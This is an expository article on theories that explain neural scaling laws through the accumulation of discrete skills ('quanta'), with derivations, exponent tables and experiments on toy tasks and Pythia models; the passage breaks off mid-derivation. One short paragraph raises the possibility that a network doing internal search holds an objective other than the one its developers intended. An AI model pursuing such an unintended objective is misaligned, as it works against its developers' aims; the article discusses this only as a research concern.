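# Models that explain neural scaling by the accumulation of discrete skills

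## Smooth loss curves and sudden abilities

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a neural network's average error to its size, the amount of data it trains on and the length of its training. Researchers have studied them most closely in language models, whose average error falls along a smooth and predictable curve as they grow. But scores on tests of particular abilities, such as translation or multi-step reasoning, often stay at the level of guessing across many model sizes and then climb steeply. One family of theories explains both facts by treating a trained network as a collection of separate skills, and scaling as the addition of more skills. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known theory of this kind.

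### What training reduces

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training reduces the model's *loss*, which is its average prediction error. For language models, this is the cross-entropy on the next token, calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then averaging over a large body of text. The loss on a single token is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of one half, and 4.6 for one in a hundred.

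The model computes its probabilities with *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside the network. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion. Parameters start at roughly random values, and a procedure called gradient descent improves them. It takes a batch of training text, works out for each parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss on that batch, and moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. One such update is a *training step*. Because the procedure only works to lower the loss, an ability such as addition or translation develops only if it helps predict the text.

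N usually stands for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens and S for the number of steps. If training uses each token only once, D equals S times the number of tokens in a batch, so more data and longer training are equivalent. They differ when training repeats the same text. Total compute is roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so for a fixed amount of compute, a larger network has to be trained on less text.

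Scaling cannot bring the loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable. Most sentences, for example, could reasonably end with any of several words. The part of the loss that scaling cannot remove is L_∞, and the rest, L − L_∞, is the *excess loss*.

### Power laws with small exponents

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. Suppose a network's excess loss is proportional to N^(−0.5), where N is the number of parameters, and equals 1 at 1 million parameters. The excess loss is then 0.5 at 4 million parameters, 0.25 at 16 million and 0.125 at 64 million, so each halving takes four times as many parameters. The number 0.5 is the *scaling exponent*, written α_N for parameters, α_D for data and α_S for steps. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line, and the exponent gives its steepness.

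The exponents for language models were much smaller. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When only the number of parameters N limited performance, the loss fell as N^(−0.076). When only the number of training tokens D did, it fell as D^(−0.095). When compute was divided optimally between model size and data, the loss fell as compute to the power −0.050. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplied the loss by 0.95, and at that rate, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

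The Kaplan fits have no L_∞ in them. They describe the whole loss, as if it could fall to zero, although the same paper acknowledges that the curve must flatten before then. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

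The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the entropy of text, which is the loss of a perfect predictor. The other two terms are the loss added by the network's finite size and by finite training. Chinchilla, the model that came out of this work, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.94, of which 0.25 comes from those two terms.

| Law | What falls | Exponent | Drop from one doubling | Scaling needed to halve it |
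|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, parameters | whole loss | 0.076 | 5% | about 9,000× |
| Kaplan, data | whole loss | 0.095 | 6% | about 1,500× |
| Kaplan, compute | whole loss | 0.050 | 3% | about 1,000,000× |
| Hoffmann, parameters | the size term only | 0.34 | 21% | about 8× |
| Hoffmann, data | the data term only | 0.28 | 18% | about 12× |

At 400 million parameters, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts almost the same gain from doubling a network as the Kaplan law does, so the table does not show that they found scaling to be four times as effective. With unlimited data, their formula gives a loss of about 2.17 at that size, of which 0.48 depends on the size of the network and the rest is a fixed floor. Doubling the network cuts the 0.48 by a fifth and the total by just under 5%. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different text and different tokens. At 70 billion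 parameters, the total falls by only 1% per doubling under the same formula, and a power law without a floor would be badly off. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving out the floor can easily understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. Skill-based theories predict the excess loss, which is the part above the floor, so a published exponent can be tested against them only if one knows whether the fit included a floor.

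The two groups also disagreed about how to divide additional compute between network size and data. The Kaplan fits imply that ten times the compute should go to a network 5.5 times larger trained on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow in equal proportion, and they supported this by showing that Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model with four times as many parameters that had used the same compute on far less text. They attributed the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the updates over the run) and partly to the smaller networks in the earlier work. Barkeshli and colleagues could reproduce the disagreement by changing whether N includes the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors. The exponents therefore depend on conventions and procedures as well as on language itself, so a theory should not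 get much credit for matching one of them to the second decimal place.

The overall shape of the loss curve is better established. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), still presents the relation as smooth and predictable, with each doubling of model or data lowering the loss by a few percent. Barkeshli and colleagues compared power laws with the obvious alternative, an exponential decay towards a floor. In experiments ranging from natural language to very simple artificial sequences, power laws fitted the dependence on data with 50 to 100 times less squared error, and the dependence on parameters with 5 to 100 times less, with one exception for parameters. However, Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best model size for a given compute budget bends away from a straight line at large budgets, and they did not explain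 why.

A good fit also does not explain why the loss follows a power law, or what changes inside the network as it does. Zhao (2026) remarks in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law can summarise what happens without supplying a full causal mechanism.

### The puzzle

*Emergence* is the sudden appearance of an ability at some scale or moment of training. Jason Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022 that an ability is emergent if models perform at chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it, a definition that van Duijn and colleagues adopt. One of their examples is few-shot translation, in which the model has to translate a new sentence after seeing a handful of translated ones in the prompt. Small and somewhat larger models fail at this, and then scores rise sharply over a fairly narrow range of sizes.

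It would be easy to forecast the loss of the next, larger model in such a series from the smaller ones, but hard to forecast whether it will be able to translate. Some researchers dispute the second point and attribute the jumps in ability to the way tests score answers. In a talk also titled *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud (2023) called the sudden changes "slightly controversial now" and moved on for lack of time.

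Michaud and colleagues propose that "smooth scaling laws average over small discrete jumps in model performance". Suppose one skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. Performance on a test made up only of such tokens would improve sharply, but the average loss over all text would fall by only 0.0004, too little to see on a curve whose height is around 2. In the Hoffmann formula, doubling a network of 70 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.0175, and about 44 such skills would account for that gain. If the network learned these skills one by one, each in a single jump, its loss curve would still look smooth.

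This shows only that the proposal is possible. A smooth average is just as compatible with thousands of abilities that each improve gradually, so deciding between the two requires looking at separate tasks or tokens. Any long enough list of small jumps gives a smooth curve, but a power law also requires the jumps to shrink along the list in a particular way. Michaud and colleagues get this by assuming that some skills are needed far more often than others.

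### Heuristics, general algorithms and search

Even if networks do accumulate skills, it is still unclear what a skill is. Michaud and colleagues count both retrieving a fact and carrying out an algorithm as skills. In one of their examples, a model could correctly continue a text that begins "2534 + 7261 =" either by having memorised the answer or by doing the arithmetic. Memorising soon becomes impractical, because a table of all sums of two four-digit numbers has 81 million entries. Several methods are better than a table, and it matters a good deal which one a network has learned.

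A *heuristic* is a rule that applies to a limited set of inputs and gives a useful but partial answer. For example, you can estimate 2,538 + 7,264 by adding the leading digits, 25 and 72, to get about 9,700. That is close enough for many purposes, but the rule ignores the remaining digits and so cannot give the exact sum.

A *general algorithm* is one procedure that solves every case of a task, such as the method taught in school for adding numbers column by column. If the units digits are 8 and 4, they make 12, so you write 2 and carry 1. If the tens digits are 3 and 6, they make 10 with the carried 1, so you write 0 and carry 1 again, and you continue the same way through the remaining columns. The same few instructions work for numbers of any length, including numbers that nobody has added before.

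*Internal search* is a computation inside the network that generates candidate answers or plans, scores them against an objective and picks one. A chess player does something similar when they think through several moves, imagine the opponent's replies, judge which resulting position is closest to a win, and play accordingly. Search can be very general, but a general algorithm need not involve search. Column addition, for example, never compares candidate answers. It is also not always possible to tell from the outside whether search is happening. A player who follows the rule "always recapture" and a player who calculates five moves deep will make the same move in many positions, and will differ only where the rule is wrong.

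A network that runs a search must contain an objective to score candidates, and training may have produced a different objective from the one its developers intended. If capable networks are mostly large collections of heuristics, they may have no single internal objective, so people who worry about unintended objectives care whether the skill-based account is right.

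## How many discrete skills add up to a power law

Michaud and colleagues rest their theory on three informal conjectures, which together make up the *quantization hypothesis*:

1. Many prediction problems, including next-token prediction, break down into a list of separate pieces of knowledge or skill. A network has either learned a given piece or it hasn't, and its loss depends only on which pieces it has learned.
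2. Some pieces reduce the loss more than others, which gives the list a natural order. Well-trained networks learn the pieces in that order, so scaling just takes a network further down the list.
3. The share of predictions that need each piece follows a power law along the list.

They call each piece a *quantum*, after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks, and they call the ordered list the *Q Sequence*. (Engineers also speak of quantization when they store a network's parameters at lower precision, which is unrelated.)

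The paper defines a quantum as "an indivisible computational module", and the term covers anything that "retrieves a fact, implements an algorithm, or more generally corresponds to some basic skill". One quantum could retrieve the capital of France, another could add numbers by the column method, and a third could put a comma after "a few moments later".

This definition is broad and gives no test for where one quantum ends and the next begins. Carrying a digit might be its own quantum or part of column addition. A network that memorised sums would have many rarely used quanta, while one that learned the column method would have a single quantum that it used all the time. The derivation below applies to both networks because it depends only on how many predictions need a quantum and how much the quantum lowers the loss on each of them. So even a perfect fit between the theory and a loss curve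 would not show whether the skills are heuristics or general algorithms.

The fixed order is a strong claim because it implies that a large network has every skill a smaller one has, plus others. Michaud and colleagues concede that scaling might instead completely change what networks learn.

### From use frequencies to excess loss

Let p_k be the use frequency of the k-th quantum, meaning the share of predictions that need it. The power-law conjecture is that p_k ∝ k^-(α+1) for some α above zero. Dividing k^-(α+1) by ζ(α+1), the infinite sum 1 + 2^-(α+1) + 3^-(α+1) + …, makes the shares add up to 1.

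Now suppose that each prediction needs one quantum. On the predictions that need quantum k, the loss is b until the network learns it and a afterwards, with the same b and a for every quantum. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

L_n = a × (p_1 + … + p_n) + b × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

Because the shares add up to 1, this is the same as

L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

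As n grows, the sum on the right shrinks to zero, so L_∞ = a. The excess loss is (b − a) times the share of predictions whose quantum the network has not yet learned.

It remains to see how fast the unmet share falls. Cut the list into blocks that double in length, say quanta 1,001 to 2,000, then 2,001 to 4,000, then 4,001 to 8,000. Each block has twice as many quanta as the one before, and each of those quanta has a use frequency 2^-(α+1) times as high. The block as a whole therefore serves 2 × 2^-(α+1) = 2^-α times as many predictions. Each doubling of n strikes one block off the front of the remaining list, which multiplies everything that remains by 2^-α. That is what a power law with exponent α does. Michaud and colleagues get the same result by replacing the sum with an integral, which also supplies the constant:

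L_n − L_∞ ≈ (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^-α

The loss curve follows a power law only because the model assumes that the frequencies with which quanta are used also follow one. If each quantum were used in half as many predictions as the one before it, learning one more quantum would halve the excess loss, and the curve would be exponential. If there were a finite number of quanta, all equally common, the excess loss would fall linearly to zero.

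This moves the question from networks to data, and asks why the skills needed for prediction should follow a power law. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) criticizes the whole family of models for leaving this unexplained, and tries to derive the structure of the data from a more basic process. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from the fact that a word's frequency in text is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. It sets out the assumptions needed to get from there to a scaling law, through the growth of vocabulary and entropy with the length of a text, but it leaves open why the entropy of language grows as a power law. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) derives the power law from dependencies between skills, which the original model ignores.

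The derivation also assumes that each prediction depends on only one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such predictions *monogenic*, by analogy with traits that depend on a single gene. If a prediction depended on several quanta, the value of learning one could depend on which others the network had already learned. The loss would then no longer split into a separate term for each quantum, so one could not simply add up the terms for the unlearned quanta. They suspect that most tokens in natural text are *polygenic*, meaning that several quanta contribute to the prediction.

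### When some quanta help more than others

The remaining assumption is that every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount, b − a, each time a prediction needs it. The paper's appendix drops this assumption in two ways.

In one version, a network without the right quantum can only guess according to how common each token is. The loss on a prediction that needs quantum k is then −ln p_k before the network learns it, and zero afterwards. Rare quanta now help more per use than common ones. With α at 0.083, a value that Michaud and colleagues measured on language models, learning the commonest quantum saves about 2.5 per use and learning the millionth saves about 17.5. The excess loss becomes

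L_n − L_∞ ≈ n^-α × (A + B ln n)

where A and B depend only on α. This is the old power law with a logarithmic correction, and the paper says that one can ignore the correction for very large n.

The size of the correction depends on α. At α = 0.4 it is fairly small, and the slope of the curve at a million quanta is about 0.34. At α = 0.083 the slope at a million quanta is only about 0.048, and it comes within 10% of 0.083 only at around 10^46 quanta, which no network will ever reach. (These figures are calculated from the paper's formula and do not appear in the paper.) Conversely, a measured slope of 0.083 at a million quanta would imply an α of about 0.125. The curve would still look like a power law over any measurable range, but its slope would be a poor guide to the use frequencies.

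In the other version, learning a quantum multiplies the probability of the right token by a fixed factor C. Each use then reduces the loss by ln C, however rare the quantum is, and the power law is exact again. The starting loss can vary from quantum to quantum, as long as the reduction doesn't. Random variation in the reduction around an average would also have little effect, but a trend along the list would change the exponent. If the reduction per use shrank as k^-0.1, for example, the excess loss would fall as n^-(α+0.1). A loss curve reflects the product of use frequency and benefit, so one cannot recover either factor from it without assuming something about the other.

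### The length of the tail

The value of α determines how much of the loss comes from rare skills. Michaud and colleagues found a scaling exponent α_N of 0.083 across six Pythia language models of different sizes. They assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, which makes α equal to α_N. For multitask sparse parity, a toy task made up of 500 small puzzles of unequal frequency, they chose an α of 0.4. The table shows results for both values and for 0.34, the exponent on the size term in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. All the entries are calculated from the basic formula, assuming equal benefit per use, and none comes from either paper.

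| | α = 0.083 | α = 0.34 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that need the commonest quantum | 8% | 28% | 32% |
| Quanta that together serve half of all predictions | about 2,400 | 4 | 3 |
| Predictions still unmet after 1,000 quanta | 54% | 8% | 5% |
| Predictions still unmet after 1 million quanta | 30% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Growth in n that halves the excess loss | about 4,200× | about 8× | under 6× |

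At α = 0.4, a small core of skills serves most predictions, and the rest add refinements. At α = 0.083, there is hardly any such core. When the ranked list of skills is split into blocks, each twice as long as the one before, each block serves 94% as many predictions as the previous one, so the total per block falls slowly. The second skill serves 47% as many predictions as the first. This is close to the pattern in ordinary text, where the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common.

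If this picture were literally true of language models, almost everything a larger model learned would rarely be needed. The thousandth quantum would matter for one prediction in 22,000, and the millionth for one in 40 million. A network that had learned a million quanta would need a total of 4.2 billion to halve its remaining excess loss. The last of these would come up about once in 340 billion predictions, while the Pythia models trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

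Such a small exponent would also make it hard to understand a network by listing its skills. Michaud and colleagues suggest that, if their hypothesis is right, understanding a network reduces to enumerating its discrete skills, which they call quanta. At α = 0.083, the 2,400 most frequently used quanta would account for half of all predictions, and the top million for 70%. Reaching 90% would take some 600 billion quanta, more than three times the number of parameters in GPT-3.

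The longest tail is probably an overestimate. Michaud and colleagues report an exponent of 0.083 for the mean loss and do not mention subtracting a floor. Like the Kaplan fits, theirs probably understates the exponent because it counts irreducible noise as unlearned skill. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.34 shows how much this can matter, although they used different text and models. With that exponent, the tail is nearly as short as in the toy task, and a million quanta cover more than 99% of predictions.

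The exponent also changes if the list of quanta is finite. If α is 0.083 but the Q Sequence stops after a billion quanta, the excess loss of a network that has learned a million of them would fall with an exponent of about 0.19. This is more than twice the value for an endless list, because a large part of the tail that the formula sums over is missing. To keep the exponent within a tenth of 0.083, the list would have to contain more than three trillion times as many quanta as the network had learned. It seems more likely that some of these idealisations are wrong than that language contains that many distinct skills.

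### Hutter's learner, which only memorises

Michaud and colleagues call Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) arguably the closest prior work to their own. Hutter looked for the simplest model in which error falls as a power of the amount of data with a small exponent. Standard theory predicted exponents of 1/2 or 1 for any model with a fixed, finite number of parameters, but language models showed much smaller ones. Hutter conjectured that any explanation would need data of unbounded complexity, which no finite model can fully learn.

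In his model, each example carries one feature from an infinite list, such as a word, and the feature alone determines the right answer. The learner is a lookup table. If it has seen the feature before, it recalls the answer, and if it hasn't, it makes an error. So the chance of an error after D examples is the chance that the next feature is a new one:

E_D = p_1(1 − p_1)^D + p_2(1 − p_2)^D + …

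Here p_k is the share of examples that carry feature k, and (1 − p_k)^D is the probability that none of the D examples so far had it. A feature that occurs once in 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of being new after 1,000 examples. Nearly all features much more common than one in D have already appeared, and much rarer ones seldom occur, so most errors involve features with a frequency of around 1/D. Ecologists used the formula earlier to calculate the chance that the next animal caught belongs to a species nobody has recorded yet.

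How the error falls with D depends on the feature frequencies. If there are only m features, all equally common, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−D/m). If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls roughly as 1/D, a far steeper power law than those observed in language models. If the frequencies follow a *Zipf distribution*, a power law in rank with p_k ∝ k^-(α+1), the error falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The exponent is 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.091 for α = 0.1, and Hutter's fits to computed learning curves came close to both values.

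He also tried real words, using the first 20,469 words of a book from a standard text collection. More than half of the distinct words occurred only once. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well, but with more data the true error fell faster than the fit, because the text had only finitely many distinct words. The same thing happens when a Q Sequence stops.

Hutter's power law holds for the average over many runs, and a single run is extremely noisy. Each prediction is either right or wrong, so when the average error is 1%, the standard deviation of a single outcome is about 10%. It would take well over 100 runs to see the curve at that point, and more as the error fell further. Hutter found that if the errors are averaged over the course of a run, a single run of about 500 examples gives an excellent signal. Most of the noise comes from scoring one prediction at a time, so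 a large test set would also remove most of it.

The quantization model keeps Hutter's list and frequencies but changes the items on the list. His learner stores answers and cannot generalise to anything it has not seen, whereas a quantum can be a skill that covers endlessly many inputs, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Hutter had considered this extension. He noted that his analysis would nearly carry over if all inputs could be divided in advance into cells of similar cases, and this division did not change as more data came in. He thought it more plausible that the division would depend on the data, and that this would affect the scaling. The first conjecture of the quantization hypothesis in effect assumes the fixed division that he doubted.

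Michaud and colleagues made three other changes. In their model, a network learns a quantum only after seeing it in some threshold number of examples, well above one, which reduces the variance. They include the number of parameters, which Hutter left out. They also trained networks to check whether the mechanism occurs in practice. Hutter had called his own model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning, though he believed that it captured a true reason for scaling with data. He did not know whether his formula for the exponent would hold beyond the model. The quantization model gives the same exponent for data, α/(α+1), and researchers still build on it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the derivation to model training on a limited supply of unique text.

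Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, reports that research on debugging, assembly and repair work independently arrived at the same exponent, with tasks in place of quanta. He takes this as a sign that a learning curve's shape depends mostly on how often different situations come up and only secondarily on the learner. He also shows that two other mechanisms produce curves of the same shape. One is ordinary gradient descent on a smooth problem where errors in different directions shrink at different rates; in that case, nothing is learned all at once. Novikov concludes that nobody can infer a learner's internal structure from its learning curve.

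This is one more reason to look for discrete skills in individual tasks rather than in the loss curve. Novikov also acknowledges a weakness in his own version, in which the learner has either mastered a situation or hasn't. It can't represent one skill making another easier to learn, or skills interfering with each other.

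## How parameters, data and training steps limit the skills learned

The formula for the excess loss depends on n, the number of quanta a network has learned, which nobody can count directly in a language model. Engineers instead choose the number of parameters N, the amount of training data D and the number of training steps S, so the theory needs a rule for converting each of these into n. Michaud and colleagues propose three such rules, each of which assumes that only one resource is scarce.

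### From resources to quanta

Suppose that data and training time are plentiful and the network is too small. If every quantum takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for about n = N/C quanta. The excess loss falls as n^-α, so it also falls as N^-α, and

α_N = α

The value of C does not matter, but it has to be the same for every quantum. If rarer skills took up more room, with the k-th quantum needing room in proportion to k^0.5, n would grow only as N^(1/1.5) and α_N would be α/1.5.

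Now suppose that the network is large and that training goes over a fixed set of D examples as many times as is useful. Michaud and colleagues assume that the network learns a quantum only if at least τ examples in the set use it. As a precedent, they cite small algorithmic tasks on which networks show "grokking", a delayed jump from memorising the training examples to solving new ones. A set of D examples contains about D × p_k that use quantum k, so the last quantum the network can learn is the one for which

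D × p_n = τ

Since p_n ∝ n^-(α+1), this gives n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)). Putting that into n^-α gives

α_D = α/(α+1)

Increasing the data adds fewer skills than increasing the parameters by the same factor, because each further skill is rarer than the last. With α = 1, for example, the skill at position 2,000 is a quarter as common as the one at position 1,000. Doubling the number of skills then halves the excess loss, and it takes twice the parameters but four times the data.

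Training steps become the limit when a network makes a single pass over fresh text and training ends too soon. The loss is an average over a batch. A quantum that matters for one prediction in 1,000 can therefore change the average by only a thousandth of what it saves on each of those predictions, and it pulls on the parameters weakly. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the time to learn a quantum may then be proportional to 1/p_k. If the commonest quantum takes T steps, the n-th takes T × n^(α+1), so after S steps the network has learned n = (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) quanta, and

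α_S = α/(α+1)

This assumes that the network learns all the quanta in parallel, each at its own rate. Other accounts of how gradient descent learns a skill give different formulas for α_S.

The relation between the exponents does not depend on the use frequencies. Both α_D and α_S should equal α_N/(α_N+1), which is always smaller than α_N. The difference is easy to detect when the exponents are large, since an α_N of 1 implies an α_D of 0.5. It is much harder to detect with the small exponents of language models, since an α_N of 0.083 implies an α_D of 0.077, and few experiments could tell those two numbers apart.

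### A task with known skills and frequencies

Nobody knows what the quanta are in natural text or how often each is needed. Michaud and colleagues therefore built a dataset, *multitask sparse parity*, in which they chose both.

The multitask sparse parity task consists of 500 small puzzles. Each input is a string of 600 bits. The first 500 are control bits, and exactly one of them is 1. Its position determines which puzzle the network must solve. The other 100 are task bits, set at random. Each puzzle has its own hidden set of three task bits, chosen once before training, and the answer is whether their sum is odd or even. Suppose puzzle 17 uses task bits 4, 31 and 90. If control bit 17 is 1 and those three task bits are 1, 0 and 1, the sum is 2 and the answer is "even". Flipping any one of the three changes the answer to "odd", and flipping any of the other 97 task bits has no effect on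 it.

Parity is a good stand-in for an indivisible skill because knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found two of the three bits still does no better than chance, since the third bit reverses the answer half the time. The puzzles are also independent, so knowing the hidden set of bits in one doesn't help find the set in another, though later versions of the task make some puzzles depend on others.

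The frequency of the k-th most common puzzle is proportional to k^-(α+1), with α = 0.4. With 500 puzzles, the most common makes up about 35% of all examples and the rarest about one in 17,000.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on this task with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. Each neuron is connected to all 600 input bits, so the networks had roughly 6,000 to 300,000 parameters. To study N, they varied the width and trained each network on freshly generated examples, 20,000 per step for 200,000 steps. To study S, they followed the loss within a single such run. To study D, they used a network wide enough that its size did not limit performance, trained it repeatedly on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples, and recorded its performance at the point where the average test loss was lowest, a practice called *early stopping*.

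The average loss fell along an approximate power law in all three experiments. On each individual puzzle, however, the loss stayed level for a while and then dropped towards zero. The drop came at a different network size, amount of data or number of steps for different puzzles, and generally came first for the common ones. Many such drops added together produced the smooth average.

The results were noisier for network size than for data. Michaud and colleagues suspect that the random starting values of the parameters partly determine which puzzles a small network learns. If so, a larger network can lack skills that a smaller one has, and the order of the Q Sequence holds only on average.

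The task tested whether ordinary training learns skills in order of their frequency, and whether the three conversions give the right exponents. The order was roughly as expected, but the exponents matched much less closely. Because discrete skills and power-law frequencies were built into the task, it could not show that language has either.

### Where the exponents go wrong

With α = 0.4, the formula for steps predicts an α_S of 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, but Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.45. Doubling the number of training steps removed 27% of the excess loss, rather than the predicted 18%.

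Part of the reason is that the network learned rare puzzles faster than expected under the theory. Learning time grew as p_k^-0.81 instead of p_k^-1. A puzzle 100 times rarer than another took only about 42 times as many steps to learn, instead of 100 times as many, so the network had seen fewer than half as many examples of it when it solved it. The assumption that every skill takes the same number of examples to learn is therefore not quite right, even in a task designed around it.

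Michaud and colleagues attribute the steep curve to this faster learning, but it explains only part of the steepness. If learning time is proportional to p_k^-0.81, the n-th puzzle takes time proportional to n^(0.81 × 1.4), or n^1.13. The formula then gives an α_S of 0.4/1.13, or about 0.35, which closes only about two fifths of the gap between 0.29 and 0.45.

Much of the remaining discrepancy may arise because the toy task has only 500 puzzles, while the derivation assumes an endless list. A finite list gives a steeper curve. Over the first hundred puzzles, the share of unsolved examples falls on average as n^-0.50 rather than n^-0.4. Combined with the measured learning times, that gives an α_S of about 0.44. These figures are not in the paper. They follow from the definition of the task and depend on which part of the curve one fits. Between the tenth and hundredth puzzles, for instance,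 the average slope is 0.61. If this explanation is right, the discrepancy comes from the toy task and not from the conversion from steps to skills.

Michaud and colleagues also repeated the experiments with other values of α, in 467 training runs. Every curve still looked like a power law, but the exponents strayed from the formulas in several ways:

- α_N was below α when α was small and above it when α was large. They suggest that a larger network may not only have more room but also be easier to train.
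- α_S was consistently higher than predicted.
- α_D was much higher than predicted when α was small.

For the data exponent, the researchers counted the puzzles that each network learned, including any that it learned after the early-stopping point. This count grew roughly as D^(1/(α+1)), as the theory predicts. The link from data to skills therefore seems sound, and the error seems to arise between skills and loss. They think early stopping caused it by ending training before the network had learned all the puzzles that the data allowed, and they note that they had not regularised the networks (that is, applied any of the usual methods against memorising the training set). The short list of puzzles would also push the exponent up, most strongly for small α, where the missing tail is largest, but it would not explain why α_N fell below α.

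### Exponents from language models

Michaud and colleagues used the Pythia models as a check on real text. These models share the same training data, and their developers saved copies throughout training. The researchers measured the loss of seven of them, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings), on about 10 million held-out tokens. They calculated the exponent of 0.083 from the six smaller models, leaving out the largest because it did not fit the curve.

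An α_N of 0.083 implies an α_S of 0.077, but evaluations of the four smallest models at 143 points during training gave exponents between 0.037 and 0.06. Ten times the training would lower the loss by 16% at the predicted rate, but by 8% to 13% at the measured rates.

This error is in the opposite direction from the one in the toy task, where steps helped more than expected. Applying the toy task's correction would make the error larger, because learning times of p_k^-0.81 would raise the prediction to about 0.095. One possible reason for the error is that the four models are small. The formula for steps assumes that the network has room for everything it has time to learn, but a small network may run out of room late in training, which flattens its curve. A loss floor that was not subtracted would also flatten it. Neither explanation depends much on whether skills are discrete.

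Comparing published exponents for parameters and data gives no clearer answer. The table's predictions for Kaplan and colleagues and for Hoffmann and colleagues are calculated from their published parameter exponents.

| | α_N | Predicted α_D or α_S | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask sparse parity, steps | 0.4 (α, set by design) | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Pythia, steps | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037 to 0.06 |
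| Kaplan and colleagues, data | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, data | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The Kaplan fits give a larger exponent for data than for parameters, which the quantization model does not allow for any value of α. But these fits include no floor on the loss, which distorts both exponents. The result of Hoffmann and colleagues is closer to the model's prediction than to the simplest alternative, that the two exponents are equal.

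Michaud and colleagues plotted many more pairs of exponents, which Pablo Villalobos had compiled from earlier studies. In most of the pairs from one study, by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, the exponent for data was smaller than the exponent for parameters, as the model requires. Overall, though, Michaud and colleagues judged the evidence "too messy to definitively support or contradict our model". For some studies, it is unclear whether the second exponent describes the amount of data or the length of training. The theory treats these as different mechanisms, although it gives them the same formula.

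The fitted exponents are also imprecise. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* fitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to 20 networks trained on 100 to 400 million tokens and got a data exponent of 0.29. Leaving out the five networks with the most data lowered it to 0.19. That change is larger than the difference between α_N and α_N/(α_N+1) at any exponent one would expect for a language model.

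### When parameters and data both run short

Each of the three conversions treats the other resources as unlimited. Real training runs are short of several at once, and the simplest way to combine the rules for parameters and data is to let the scarcer resource decide:

n = the smaller of N/C and (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), up to constants

Under this rule, a network that is short of either parameters or data gains nothing from more of the other. Michaud and colleagues list this as a weakness of their model. In practice, larger networks learn more efficiently from the same data, so more of one resource can make up for a shortage of the other.

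The rule predicts reasonably well how to divide a growing compute budget between parameters and data. Under the rule, any surplus of either is wasted, so the best plan keeps the two limits equal, which means that N should grow as D^(1/(α+1)). With α = 0.083, ten times the compute should go to 3.0 times the parameters and 3.3 times the data, which is very close to the equal growth that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. This conflicts with the Kaplan advice to use most of the extra compute on a larger network, because data has to grow faster than the network for any positive α. The model does less well for networks away from the best balance, where it treats the surplus as worthless.

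Work on the model has often treated the two limits separately. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), by William Merrill and colleagues, uses a version of it to argue that a more expressive architecture, one that can represent more kinds of computation, has a lower loss at every network size and amount of data. It derives the curves for network size and data separately and leaves a law combining them for future work.

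*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (June 2026) constructs a joint law for the setting in which computing power is plentiful but text is scarce, so a network trains on the same tokens many times. A network of 1.4 billion parameters, given 100 million tokens, had a loss of 5.30 after a single pass and 3.34 after many passes with carefully tuned settings. But repetition does not add examples of skills that the text lacks, so the paper replaces D with U, the number of *unique* tokens, in the threshold rule.

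The paper reports experiments with networks of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million unique tokens, with training settings tuned separately for every combination. The results contradict the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which adds a term for size to a term for data and so implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for every network. In the experiments, extra data helped larger networks more. Under the paper's best-fitting law, going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by about 0.26 for the smallest network and about 0.44 for the largest.

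This is what one would expect if both resources limit a single quantity, the number of skills. A small network has no room for the rare skills that the additional text would teach it. To express this without an abrupt switch from one limit to the other, the paper adds the reciprocals of the two limits:

1/n ≈ A′/N + B′/U^(1/(α+1))

If the two limits are equal, the network learns half as many quanta as either limit alone would allow. Substituting this n into the formula for the excess loss gives

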